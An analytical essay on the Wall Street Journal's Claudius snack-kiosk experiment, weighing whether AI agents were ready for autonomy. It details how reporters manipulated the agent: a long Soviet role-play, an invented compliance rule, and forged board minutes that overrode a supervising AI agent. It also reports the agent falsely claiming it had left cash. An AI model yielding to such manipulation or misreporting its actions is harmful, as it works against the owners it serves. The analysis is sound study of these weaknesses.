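# What the Wall Street Journal's Claudius Vending Experiment Shows About AI Agents' Readiness for Autonomy

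## How the newsroom experiment was set up and what happened

In November and December 2025, an AI agent named Claudius ran a snack kiosk in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom for three weeks. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, supplied the agent. Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, built the kiosk and the software around it. Claudius had instructions to make a profit. Reporters talked it into giving its stock away, and it also ordered a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of kosher wine. It ended with a loss of more than $1,000.

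The run was part of Project Vend, a series of shopkeeping experiments by Anthropic and Andon Labs. Most of the public information about it comes from *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), an article by Joanna Stern, the newspaper's technology columnist at the time, and from *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on the second phase of the series.

People read the result in opposite ways. WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025), a public-radio item, opens by warning listeners not to rush into hiring an AI bot for the job. Many commentators concluded more broadly that agents of this kind need human supervision. Anthropic describes the newsroom run as red-teaming, deliberately attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. On that view, the test succeeded because reporters managed to wreck the shop.

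Autonomy is how far an agent may act without a person approving each step. Whether an agent is ready for it depends on the degree of autonomy, the job, the customers and the possible loss. An agent might be fit to reorder crisps for an office of well-behaved accountants but unfit to do the same for investigative reporters. Serving the accountants requires only competence, which is doing the job well when customers act in good faith. The agent also needs robustness to serve the reporters, because it has to keep doing the job well when customers try to make it fail.

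### What Claudius controlled

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as ones for ordering, pricing and messaging, to take a series of actions towards a goal. It works in a loop. The model receives its instructions, the recent messages and the results of its last actions as text, then writes either a message to a person or a command to a tool, for example to change the price of a bag of crisps. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result as text, and the loop starts again. The loop continues without human intervention unless the operators have built in a step that requires it.

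So Claudius had only text to go on, and much of it came from customers. Readers commenting under Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* (2025), a summary of Stern's article, pointed out that the owner's instructions and the customers' remarks go into the same prompt with no hard barrier between them, so the model may follow a customer's message that looks like an instruction. The amount of text is also a problem, because a shop that trades for weeks produces more than fits in a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once.

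In the newsroom, Claudius had tools to order stock, set prices, keep stock records and talk to customers on Slack, the workplace chat application. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that Claudius started with a balance of $1,000 and an instruction to make money by stocking popular products from wholesalers. Staff posted requests on Slack, and Claudius shopped around for the items. At first a person approved its orders, but later it could place orders of up to $80 on its own.

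The kiosk was much simpler than the phrase "AI vending machine" suggests. It had no sensors or locks. Customers took what they wanted and paid on an honour system, and Stern stocked the shelves by hand. Claudius couldn't see whether a reporter took a chocolate bar without paying, and its stock records were only as accurate as the information people gave it. The reporters could have emptied the kiosk without messaging Claudius at all, but they persuaded it to set the price to zero first.

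Before the Journal's experiment, Anthropic had been running a version of Claudius as a shopkeeper in its San Francisco office since early 2025, starting with a trial of about a month. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's report on that trial, concludes that the company would not hire Claudius for the job. The shop lost money, and its worst single drop came from buying a lot of metal cubes, a fad among the staff, and pricing them below cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers, and for a while it told people to send payments to an account that did not exist. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, wrote in a June 2025 note, also titled *Project Vend*, that when he read about the setup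 he immediately thought of gullibility and wondered whether Anthropic's staff would resist tricking the machine, which they did not. Later versions in Anthropic's offices did better and mostly stopped losing money. By then the staff had also begun to tire of the game, so Anthropic looked for new opponents.

### The first version

Anthropic let the reporters try both setups it had used in its own offices. The newsroom began with the older one, in which Claudius worked alone and ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model from the first office trial. Anthropic had released that model in February 2025 and had since moved its own shops to newer models. Wilkins's statement that the Journal put Anthropic's most advanced model in charge of the kiosk is wrong for this half of the experiment. The error matters because the most famous episodes, including the free-for-all, the games console and the fish, all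 happened while the older model ran the kiosk.

Claudius was strict when it had only a few users. It turned down silly requests and told one journalist, "I will not be ordering PlayStation 5s under any conditions." aggregoctt's *Anthropic's AI vending machine turns communist and gives everything for free*, a repost of an article from the gaming site Dexerto, adds that at this stage Claudius negotiated over prices, suggested products and tried to raise its profits. Its owners had asked for roughly this.

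Stern then opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 colleagues, who wanted to do more than buy snacks. After leaving the Journal, she discussed the episode on a podcast, where one host called it an attempt to "jailbreak" the machine, meaning to talk a model out of its rules. Semafor's *Joanna Stern on how AI told her to quit* (2026) places the whole experiment under "stunts", which is also Stern's word for the kind of work she wants to keep doing.

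It took Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, hours and more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, standing in the basement of Moscow State University. Claudius then announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", a temporary giveaway that it presented as an experiment in supply and demand without price signals. In the announcement, which Wilkins quotes, Claudius promised that everything in the machine would be free from noon to two on a Monday. Stern describes the offer as meant to last a day.

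FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) reproduces Stern's description of how Rob Barry, the Journal's director of data journalism, got Claudius to give everything away. Barry told Claudius that it was breaking a Journal rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. He had made the rule up, but Claudius set every price to zero.

Both reporters used social engineering, which means getting a person or an agent to do something through deception or pressure instead of by breaking into software. Long wore the agent down with a story that a human shop assistant would have dismissed. Barry's claim was also false, but it resembled what new employees routinely hear. It was plausible because a newspaper does have compliance rules, its data director might well know them, and a shop on its premises should presumably follow them. That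 makes Barry's trick more worrying, at least for anyone thinking of using an agent in an ordinary company.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* mentions one possible reason Claudius stopped following its own rules, that very long chat histories had overloaded its context window. This explanation fits Long's campaign better than Barry's, since he seems to have needed far less text, although by then the channel presumably held many messages from dozens of people.

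The odd purchases came at about the same time. Claudius bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", after earlier refusing to buy one. It also ordered a live betta fish, which the Dexerto article describes as part of a morale initiative, and bottles of Manischewitz, a sweet kosher wine. The newsroom received all of these for free. TechEBlog's *Anthropic AI Vending Machine* reports that Claudius also suggested stun guns and pepper spray.

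In a smaller incident of a different kind, Claudius told one of Stern's colleagues that it had left cash for them. It had not, and it had no physical means of doing so. Language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements like this, and the invented payment account in Anthropic's office was an earlier example. The error would have sent someone looking for money that was not there even if every customer had been polite and honest.

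### The second version and the forged board papers

Anthropic then switched the newsroom to its newer setup. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, had the title of CEO and the job of supervising Claudius and protecting the profits. According to TechEBlog, discounts now needed approval. In its own offices, Anthropic had also given this setup a web browser for comparing suppliers, a way to collect payment before placing an order, and better stock records that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic had not trained a model specially for shopkeeping or added new defences against manipulation.

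For a while the arrangement held. Seymour Cash ended the giveaway, announced, "I've stopped the free promotion," and said that it would now wait for sales and monitor revenue. A supervising agent could, then, reverse a decision that Claudius on its own had left standing. (Its record in Anthropic's office gave less cause for confidence, since it had approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.)

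Long came back with a PDF she had produced, which said the kiosk was a public-benefit corporation, an American type of company whose charter commits it to a public purpose alongside profit. Its stated purpose was to bring joy and excitement to the office. She had also written minutes of a board meeting that never took place. According to TechEBlog, the minutes listed people from the Slack channel as directors and recorded a vote to halt sales and strip Seymour Cash of its authority. Wilkins quotes the forged resolution as ordering a "temporary suspension of all for-profit vending activities".

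Claudius passed the documents to Seymour Cash, and accounts differ on what happened next. The Decoder reports that both agents accepted the resolution without question. Wilkins writes that Seymour Cash put up a bit of a fight before giving way, and TechEBlog describes an argument between the two agents. These last two accounts are more detailed and agree with each other, so "without question" is probably too strong. Either way, prices went back to zero, and the experiment was more or less over.

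Long's attack was cleverer than the Soviet vending machine because it let the agents go on believing they were running a business and invoked the authority of the board, the one body that can normally overrule a CEO. If the papers had been genuine, the agents would have been right to obey them, and an agent that ignored its own board would be alarming in a different way. Their mistake was to treat a file that a customer had uploaded as proof of who was in charge. An obvious check was to ask Anthropic or Andon Labs, which had set up the business and appointed Seymour Cash. Wilkins mentions the initial resistance but records no such check.

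The forgery also worked on a considerably newer model with a supervisor in place, after the setup had resisted the free promotion. This episode is evidence against blaming the whole affair on an outdated model.

### How much Claudius lost

The published figures differ. According to the headline of Stern's article, Claudius lost "hundreds of dollars", but in the text she writes that it was more than $1,000 in the red and that the newsroom returned the PlayStation. Wilkins puts the debt at about $1,000. AdExchanger's *Anthropic’s Vending Machine Goes Rogue; OpenAI Won’t Take Its Medicine* (2025) reports that Claudius spent more than twice its budget, and TechEBlog reports that the machine lost "thousands".

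Most of this can be reconciled by distinguishing two meanings of "in the red." Claudius began with $1,000. Taken literally, $1,000 in the red means a balance of minus $1,000, so the shop had paid out at least $2,000 more than it took in. That agrees with AdExchanger's remark about the budget. Taken loosely, the phrase means a total loss of a little over $1,000, which is how The Decoder puts it.

The console probably explains the "hundreds of dollars" in the headline. A PlayStation 5 sold for roughly $500 in the United States at the time, so a refund to the shop's account would have cut a deficit of a bit more than $1,000 to several hundred. If the deficit is read literally, as debt, the shop would also have lost its starting balance, for a total loss of around $1,500. Stern's two figures are compatible with either reading. TechEBlog's "thousands" is the outlier and is best ignored unless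 it refers to gross spending.

The $1,000 loss covers only the first phase of the experiment, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone. Stern gives the figure directly after the fish and the wine, before the second version appears, and the Dexerto article says the machine had passed $1,000 in losses by the end of the first phase. Retellings tend to attach the figure to the whole experiment, and Wilkins gives it after describing the boardroom coup. The figure is almost no guide to how much the newer model and its supervisor lost. They may have lost little, since there cannot have been much left to give away.

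### The console and the $80 limit

The PlayStation was the largest purchase of the experiment and is the hardest to explain. Claudius was eventually allowed to order items without approval, but only up to $80 each, and the PlayStation cost about six times that. Stern says Claudius "approved" the purchase. Neither Wilkins nor Slashdot names a person who signed off on it or explains how the order went through. One Slashdot reader suggested buying seven $79 gift cards as a way around the limit.

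Leaving the gift cards aside, there seem to be two possibilities. One is that a person approved the games console. If Claudius could spend up to $80 on its own, larger orders presumably still went to a human, as all orders had at the start. Anthropic was stricter in its own offices, where it gave Claudius no means of payment so that it would always have to ask a human before buying. If a person did approve the console, then the experiment had human oversight in the sense of prior approval, and the approver allowed the purchase, perhaps because it was funny or because the point was to see what would happen.

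The other possibility is that the $80 limit was only a sentence in Claudius's instructions. Ordinary software enforces a fixed rule, such as a minimum price or a spending cap, and no conversation with the agent can change it. An instruction in a prompt lacks that protection, and the reporters had talked Claudius out of its instruction to make a profit.

The first explanation seems more likely, since someone had to pay for the console with real money, but the published accounts do not settle it. The answer affects how much blame the agent deserves. If a person approved the console, the most expensive mistake of the three weeks was partly human, and it happened at the kind of checkpoint that critics of the experiment want more of. If nobody did, the newsroom's only reported spending limit failed the first time anyone tested it.

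## The view that agents are not ready to work without human oversight

Stern published her article on 18 December 2025. Over the next few weeks, most of the other journalists, newsletter writers, analysts and software firms who drew lessons from it agreed that agents like Claudius were not ready to run a business alone. They agreed much less about the remedy, and fewer asked for a human supervisor than one might expect from the story's reputation.

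### What the press concluded

Stern is harsh about the software but proposes no remedy. Her article opens with a mock résumé for Claudius that lists "total disregard for profit margins" among its skills. She calls Claudius and Seymour Cash "a case study in how inadequate and easily distracted this software can be." The words "can be" make this a fairly modest claim, which one bad case is enough to support. It would take more cases to show how badly agents usually perform.

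Stern never writes in her article that a person must stay in charge. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, told her that something like Claudius would probably make its owner a lot of money one day. She replies, "OK, one day, sure," and turns to how readily her colleagues had come to treat Claudius as a co-worker, which struck her as more immediate.

Wilkins, who covers technology and labour for the news site Futurism, goes much further. He asks whether readers still think AI is ready to revolutionise the economy, and calls the technology "woefully underdeveloped for real-world economic tasks." One kiosk is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Unlike The Decoder, he also doesn't mention that Anthropic's own office kiosk had started to turn a profit after software updates and tighter controls. That profit hardly refutes his claim, but it counts somewhat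 against it, because selling snacks is a real-world economic task.

Wilkins also seems to have started the most persistent error in the coverage, the claim that the Journal was testing Anthropic's "most advanced" model. The first version ran on an older model. The second ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was no longer Anthropic's most advanced model once the company released the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, while the kiosk was still open. *Anthropic's new advanced AI tried to run a vending machine*, from the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, repeats Wilkins's headline almost word for word. Beam AI's *What Anthropic's Vending Machine Disaster Teaches Us About Enterprise AI Agents* also says that Anthropic handed the kiosk to its most advanced AI.

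The error makes the case against agents look stronger than it is. Readers who think the best available model cannot run a snack kiosk will reasonably assume that no model can.

Another of Wilkins's errors makes Claudius look better than it should. He writes that a member of staff persuaded the agent that charging for goods was against Journal policy. A shop assistant would be right to stop charging if they believed that. But the rule Barry invented was about disclosing identities, so Claudius made a worse mistake by giving up its revenue over something unrelated to prices.

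The trade press also took its account from Futurism. Vending Times' *AI vending not yet ready for prime time, tests reveal* (2026) deals mostly with Anthropic's first office trial and treats the newsroom run as a repeat with similar results. It also wrongly reports that Claudius sent money to accounts it had made up. Claudius told customers to pay into such an account, which put their money at risk, not the shop's.

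The Decoder reports Anthropic's conclusion, without adding its own, that training makes models too eager to help and that they need strict guardrails to stay on task. A guardrail here is any limit on what the agent can do, and it can be either a person or a few lines of code.

Republication makes the agreement look wider than it was. The text in To Vima is Stern's own. The Israeli business daily Globes also publishes Journal articles in Hebrew under the Journal's byline, as it did with *הבינה המלאכותית הופכת משקיעים פרטיים לקרנות קטנטנות* (2026), about Americans who entrust their share portfolios to AI agents. A Hebrew version of the Claudius story published this way would repeat Stern's verdict rather than add an Israeli one.

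### Newsletters, failure analysts and sellers of agents

Feldman (2025) headlined an article for small-business owners *Don't Turn Your Business Over to AI Just Yet* and supported that advice with quotations from Stern. The words "just yet" limit the advice to the time of writing, December 2025, and Feldman does not predict when it will no longer apply.

*Anthropic Let Claude Manage a Snack Machine*, an unsigned AInauten newsletter item from January 2026, makes the most direct call for oversight. It concludes that agents are close to being usable but that "supervision is not a nice-to-have." The item mixes up events from two places. At Anthropic's offices, Claudius sold goods below cost and tried to trade onion futures, which are illegal in the United States. In the newsroom, it gave away the PlayStation and ordered the fish. The item also doesn't say who should do the supervising, which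 matters because the supervisor in the newsroom's second version was another AI agent.

Memories of the Future's *With a Thankful Heart* (2025) makes a better argument. Security specialists have long complained that people are the weak point of well-defended computer systems, since an attacker can deceive an employee without touching the software. An AI agent can also be deceived, so the software now has the same weakness. An attacker who would once have needed to write code can now turn the system against the organisation it works for by telling it a convincing story. *With a Thankful Heart* predicted at least one case of serious harm in 2026 caused by people deceiving an AI. The argument doesn't depend on the kiosk, although Claudius illustrates it well.

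The same newsletter attacks Graham's suggestion that owners might soon hand a large part of a business over to models. It treats this as a plan for an economy without workers and raises concerns about what society would lose. That may be a good objection, but it is not about readiness, since it would be stronger if Claudius had been very profitable.

A few writers were less enthusiastic. Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, attributed the loss to the reporters' tricks and described the run as a stress test. FlowingData found the story a little less funny because it assumed Anthropic had known what would happen.

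*Are AI agents ready to play?*, by Margot Jantz, is an entry in Calleam's "Catalogue of Catastrophe", a list of troubled projects from around the world. Jantz praises Anthropic's openness and names several contributing factors, including that agents are easy to manipulate and that "governance and oversight structures" for them are weak. She attributes these factors to the press, and the only press report she lists is Futurism's. Wilkins does describe oversight in that report, where a human approved orders at first and Seymour Cash later brought Claudius back under control until the forged papers took away Cash's authority. But he does not name weak oversight as a cause of the losses, so that diagnosis seems to be Jantz's own. It is plausible, since nobody has explained how a console got past an $80 limit. She also blames a gap between laboratory performance and real-world readiness. That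 gap is harder to find here, because Claudius also lost money in Anthropic's first office trial, which was a real shop with real customers.

Beam AI has a commercial interest in the question. It sells software for building AI agents, and its post on the experiment ends by inviting readers to join its platform. The post describes three weaknesses:

- Claudius was so keen to help that it gave the stock away.
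- Neither agent could tell forged company papers from real ones.
- Even the improved version at Anthropic's offices nearly signed the onion contract and proposed paying staff less than the minimum wage.

This is a fair list of what went wrong. The proposed remedy is "guardrail infrastructure", meaning software that routes decisions for approval, verifies claims and records what the agent did. Beam AI advises companies to build this now rather than wait for better models, but it has a product to sell and stands to gain if they follow that advice.

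Its evidence that such measures work is also misleading. The post follows the newsroom story by reporting that the "second phase" made Claudius consistently profitable. Those profits came from Anthropic's own shops. The newsroom's second version ended with everything free again, but readers of the post will naturally assume that the Journal's kiosk recovered.

*Why Can't Claude Run a Store?*, an article on another company's website, also accepts that Claudius failed. It concludes from the boardroom coup that "AI agents do not provide good guardrails for other AI agents", because a supervisor built on the same technology has the same weaknesses. The article recommends fixed rules, without calling for human oversight: minimum prices that no customer can negotiate away, hard limits on stock, and a context window that resets with each customer, so that one reporter's 140 messages cannot build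 on each other.

The article attributes such failures to poor implementation rather than to fundamental limits of the technology. This is hard to reconcile with the guidance it cites from OWASP, an open project on software security. OWASP traces the vulnerability to the nature of generative AI and doubts that anyone can prevent it completely. The two positions are compatible only if the rules still work after someone has fooled the model, which is presumably why the article calls for putting them in code.

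Months later, the payments news site PYMNTS repeated the lesson in *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), which blames such mishaps on giving an agent a budget, a marketplace and "a little too much autonomy." This criticism is about how much autonomy the agent had, so a smaller budget might address it as well as a human supervisor would.

### The incident databases

Two public registers of harm from AI also list the case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313* records that an agent reportedly set prices to zero repeatedly, approved inappropriate purchases and lost more than its initial budget. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, lists the case in its monitor as *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials*.

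Neither register investigated the incident, though their listings look like official findings. The AI Incident Database entry is based only on Stern's report, and nearly every statement in it is qualified with "reportedly" or "alleged". Its incident date is the day her article came out, and a computer program assigned its risk category. For the OECD entry, a program also wrote the summary and the reasoning, and the OECD asks readers not to treat the contents as its official view. The summary combines the newsroom's losses with illegal offers, which probably means the onions and the low wages at Anthropic's offices.

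The OECD entry counts the case as an incident because the agent's decisions about prices and sales led directly to a loss of money, which is economic harm. It mentions no minimum loss. It notes that reporters manipulated the agent but does not distinguish harm in ordinary use from harm in a run the developer set up to see what would break.

The AI Incident Database lists the Journal and Andon Labs as both the deployers of Claudius and the parties it allegedly harmed, though Beam AI writes that Anthropic lost the $1,000. The entry's category, "lack of capability or robustness", combines two problems that are worth separating because they need different fixes. An agent may be unable to run a shop even for honest customers, or it may be able to do so until somebody lies to it.

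A listing establishes that someone published a credible account of an AI system causing a loss, which is useful to people who want to collect similar cases. It cannot show whether a human supervisor would have helped, or how often agents fail, since nobody files a report when an agent orders stock correctly.

### The argument for keeping a person in charge

None of these writers set out a complete argument for human oversight, but their points combine into a fairly strong one:

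1. A snack kiosk is about the simplest business there is.
2. Claudius had one main goal, to make a profit, and customers got it to abandon that goal just by talking to it.
3. A newer model failed as well, even with an AI supervisor whose job was to protect the profits.
4. Claudius offered to buy stun guns, pepper spray and cigarettes for an office, so its judgement was poor on safety and law as well as on money.
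5. Larger businesses give people more ways to cheat an agent and better reasons to try.
6. Therefore a person must stay in charge of agents that run businesses.

The claim that the job was simple comes from Graham, who told Stern that Anthropic chose a vending machine because nothing is more straightforward than a box where things go in, things go out and people pay for them. Critics can fairly hold Anthropic to this, but in its report on the first office trial, Anthropic stressed that the job was "far from being just a vending machine", since the agent had to maintain stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy.

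I think the report on the office trial gives the better description, and it weakens the step from kiosks to larger businesses.

Unlike an ordinary vending machine, which sells a short list of goods at fixed prices, Claudius took requests for any item from nearly 70 people and haggled with them. A job that is simple for a person can be hard for an agent if strangers can argue with it all day. An agent that matches invoices to deliveries may handle far more money and still be safer, because nobody can mislead it in conversation, as someone could by telling Claudius that it was in Moscow. The case for oversight based on Claudius applies best to other jobs in which outsiders can talk to the agent and gain by misleading it.

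The best-supported premise is that people got Claudius to give up its goal just by talking to it. Long and Barry each managed this within days of each other, using different methods and without touching the software. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested to Stern that an overfull context window may have been to blame. Even if so, that doesn't excuse the failure, since any long-running shop would face the same problem.

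Because the second version also failed, the old model alone cannot be blamed. Memories of the Future adds that having one model supervise another is a common technique in the industry, so Seymour Cash was more than a gimmick. Still, Stern reports that the new arrangement worked for a while, and Claudius again refused price cuts and special orders. It took a fairly elaborate forgery to defeat it. One successful attack proves that the arrangement could fail, but gives little idea of how often it would.

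The stun guns are a memorable example but the weakest part of the argument. Stern writes that Claudius offered to buy them, but she does not say that any arrived, who asked for them, or how hard they pushed. The cigarettes are arguably a more realistic worry, since someone of any age could take them from an unlocked cabinet. Graham told Stern that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic's users get. He did not specify which were missing, so it is hard to know whether an ordinary company's agent would have made the same offers.

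### How far the premises reach

Commentators tended to treat three claims as one: that these agents failed, that AI agents in general were not ready at the end of 2025, and that the remedy is human oversight. The premises support some of these claims much better than others.

That these agents failed is beyond serious dispute. Their job was to make money, and both versions ended up giving the stock away.

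Whether agents in late 2025 were ready to work without oversight depends on the job. The premises support the limited claim that an agent built like Claudius was then unfit to control prices and orders alone when customers could message it freely and gain by fooling it. Anthropic would probably not object, since it wrote in its report on the second phase that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" remained wide. The premises do not support Wilkins's claim about real-world economic tasks in general, because the newsroom tested one company's models in one job. They also provide little evidence of how Claudius would have treated honest customers. The newsroom's best evidence on that is Claudius's claim to have left cash for one of Stern's colleagues.

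The premises show that Claudius needed some further control, but not that the control had to be a human, because none of them is about what humans do. Seymour Cash's failure is evidence against an AI supervisor, at least in the form Anthropic tried, but not against fixed rules. A minimum price in the checkout software would have been much cheaper than a person reading Slack all day. The argument also needs the premise that a person would have caught what the agents missed and that no simpler control would have done so. None of these commentators defends that premise, and the PlayStation makes it harder to defend, since a person may well have approved it.

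## The view that the experiment was a stress test that succeeded

Anthropic accepts nearly all the facts its critics rely on, but it judges the newsroom experiment by the weaknesses the reporters exposed rather than by the kiosk's profits.

### Why Anthropic went to the newsroom

Anthropic's staff had been attacking the office shop for months. They tried to buy gold bars below market value and got Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji. Once they tired of this, Anthropic wanted new attackers and a test of Claudius in a hostile setting that the company did not control.

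The lack of control is the better reason. Employees who test their own company's product have some interest in its success, while reporters have an interest in a good story, and a shop that fails makes a better story than one that runs normally.

In Stern's article, Graham, Anthropic's head of stress-testing, called the reporters the "most eloquent red teamers that I've ever seen." He treated each failure as something to fix on the way to more capable agents. He also told Stern that earlier models would have done far worse, and that even this chaos was enormous progress.

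Stern's recollection of how the Journal was invited fits this account badly. She recalls that in mid-November Anthropic asked whether the Journal would like to be the first outsider to try a newer, supposedly smarter version, which sounds more like a product preview than a request to attack something. Anthropic's report describing the run as red-teaming came out on 18 December, the same day as her article, when everyone involved knew the outcome. A cynic could conclude that the company had relabelled a failed demonstration.

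This is probably too cynical. A company that wanted to show off would be unlikely to have started the newsroom on the older setup, which had already lost money in the company's own office.

### The shops in Anthropic's offices

Anthropic's stronger evidence comes from its own shops. In its June 2025 report on the first trial, Anthropic predicted clear paths to improvement for most of Claudius's failures, including stronger prompts, better search tools and a system for keeping customer records. It also said that a failure would mean people could not yet leave management to AI the way some programmers had begun to leave coding to it.

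Anthropic then made those changes. It replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave Claudius a database of customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders. Claudius also got better stock records, a web browser for checking prices and delivery times before quoting them, and payment links so that customers could not request something odd and then refuse to pay for it.

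The business improved and expanded, adding a second machine in San Francisco and shops in New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin were "largely eliminated". A separate agent called Clothius designed T-shirts, stress balls and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. Even some of the metal cubes became profitable, partly because Andon Labs bought a laser to engrave them in-house. The Decoder notes, however, that the route to profit exposed deep flaws in the agents' autonomy.

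This is good evidence for Graham's way of reading failures, because Anthropic named the repairs in advance and the shop did better once the company had made them. It is much weaker evidence about which repair mattered, because the models, tools and prompts all changed within a few months. Anthropic also attributes some of the improvement to its staff growing tired of pressing for discounts. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, suspected that the company had made sure its employees behaved better. Nothing in Anthropic's account supports that, and some employees were still misbehaving, such as the engineer who proposed the onion contract.

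The word "profitable" also needs qualifying. Anthropic's profit chart combines all the locations, so one shop's profits could hide another's losses. A second chart gives sales and margins for the fifteen most popular products. Anthropic did not publish full accounts, and it does not say whether it deducted the cost of running the models or of the physical labor. Andon Labs stocked the fridges and shelves, and two Anthropic employees did the same in their own offices.

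Those costs could easily decide the matter. The report's few revenue figures come from a message in which Seymour Cash, the supervising agent, set a target of $15,000 for the quarter and said the shop had taken $2,649.20 so far. (The same message gives the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low.) Cash also demanded a margin of at least 50%. Hitting the target at exactly that margin would have left $7,500 for the quarter, or less than $600 a week, which might pay one part-time shelf-stacker. Claudius had learned to sell most things for more than they cost, which is a real improvement, but a shop with a payroll would need to earn considerably more.

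### Was a full context window to blame?

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that a full context window caused Claudius to fail. This assumes that the model loses track of its instruction to make a profit as other messages pile up. Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, discussed the idea in *Reality*, a June 2026 podcast episode from Latent Space. Backlund said that very full context windows had "sort of" crashed the models in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, and that this was almost the main lesson of Vending-Bench.

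*Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson's own paper (2025), had come to nearly the opposite conclusion. They had nine models run the simulated business, each able to see only the latest 30,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) of its history. They compared the day each model's memory filled up with the day it stopped selling. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its memory filled. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167, and Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input could not by itself explain the breakdowns.

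That correlation is fragile, since it rises to about 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro. But even the higher figure would not support the context-window theory, because both dates are counted in simulated days, and a model that writes a lot each day will fill its memory and use up its 2,000-message allowance in fewer days. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ability to trade for weeks with a full memory is more useful evidence. Backlund and Petersson also gave GPT-4o mini memories of different sizes and found that it did worse with the larger ones. Long histories may well do harm, but a full window does not seem to make an agent fail at any particular moment.

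A different experiment tested the effects of the history's length and content separately. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put AI agents in charge of a simulated share portfolio. The agents' lasting goal was to hold companies with low carbon emissions, but they first had to pursue profit for a while and then switch back. The researchers count failure to switch back as a form of goal drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking period with a single meaningless message of the same length, drift fell substantially for almost every model. When they filled the history with examples of the agent replying in gibberish, drift grew with the number of examples.

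The models seemed to be copying their own earlier behaviour, although Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. This would fit what happened in the newsroom, where Long's giveaway left Claudius an example to imitate. That may be why Barry had an easier time.

The second version is harder to explain in this way. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which that version used. Told to maximise profit, Sonnet 4.5 kept to that goal through 30 rounds of news stories and messages pushing it towards lower emissions. Several models did worse when they had to continue from the record of a weaker model that had already drifted from its goal. In that test, Sonnet 4.5 with step-by-step reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it.

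Menon and colleagues also ran a much blunter test, with no long history or gradual pressure. The operator instructed the model to maximise profit, and a user immediately told it to minimise emissions. Sonnet 4.5 without extra reasoning was extremely poor at keeping to the operator's goal.

Long's forged resolution was a similar instruction, made to look official. If Sonnet 4.5 tends to follow a later instruction from a user over an earlier one from its operator, Long may not have needed a full context window for the forgery to work. The comparison is imperfect, because the simulated user was not an obvious impostor and the kiosk had a second agent to consult, but it still fits the boardroom coup better than the context-window theory does.

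### Helpfulness and missing defences

The other main cause Anthropic suspects is Claude's training to be helpful. It raised the idea in June 2025 and again in December, when it wrote that its agents had made decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice." Petersson gives the same explanation on Latent Space. Andon Labs wanted Claude to act like an entrepreneur and, when someone requested an unusual item, wait to see whether five other people wanted it too. Instead, Claude acted like an assistant and ordered the item. The same helpfulness would lead an assistant to agree when someone asks for a free snack.

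There is some support for this. During the first office trial, Anthropic found that Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. A merely gullible model should have given way on both. Arike and colleagues noticed something similar while designing their share-trading tests. Messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for example by explaining how a change of strategy would help pension funds. Blunt demands worked less well, but the researchers did not measure this effect separately.

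Helpfulness explains the office discounts better than it explains the worst moments in the newsroom. Barry and Long used an invented rule and forged board papers to demand obedience, rather than asking for favours. Stretching "helpful" to cover obedience to anyone who sounds official would make it an explanation for almost any failure.

Later evidence also complicates the theory. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes how Claude Opus 4.6, a newer Anthropic model, avoided refunds and coordinated prices in a simulation. Anthropic presumably trained that model to be helpful too. Petersson says that newer models behave less like assistants, and he links the change to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. If he is right, helpfulness training may have contributed in 2025 without being a permanent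 obstacle. A direct test would have two models that differ only in their helpfulness training run the same vending business, but neither company has reported such a test.

Another possible cause is the reduced guardrails on the kiosk's model, but the only evidence for this is Graham's word. Missing guardrails could explain why Claudius offered to buy stun guns. They are less likely to explain the free snacks, because safeguards in public chatbots mostly target dangerous content rather than pricing mistakes. Running the public model in the same kiosk would have settled the question, but nobody seems to have done so.

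The defences that Anthropic left out included classifiers, separate programs that screen messages for signs of an attack. Leaving them out makes sense in a stress test, which is meant to show what the agent does without them, but it also means that the newsroom run did not measure how well they would have worked. A classifier might have caught the agent's sudden adoption of Soviet communism, but Barry's message was more plausible and would have been much harder to flag.

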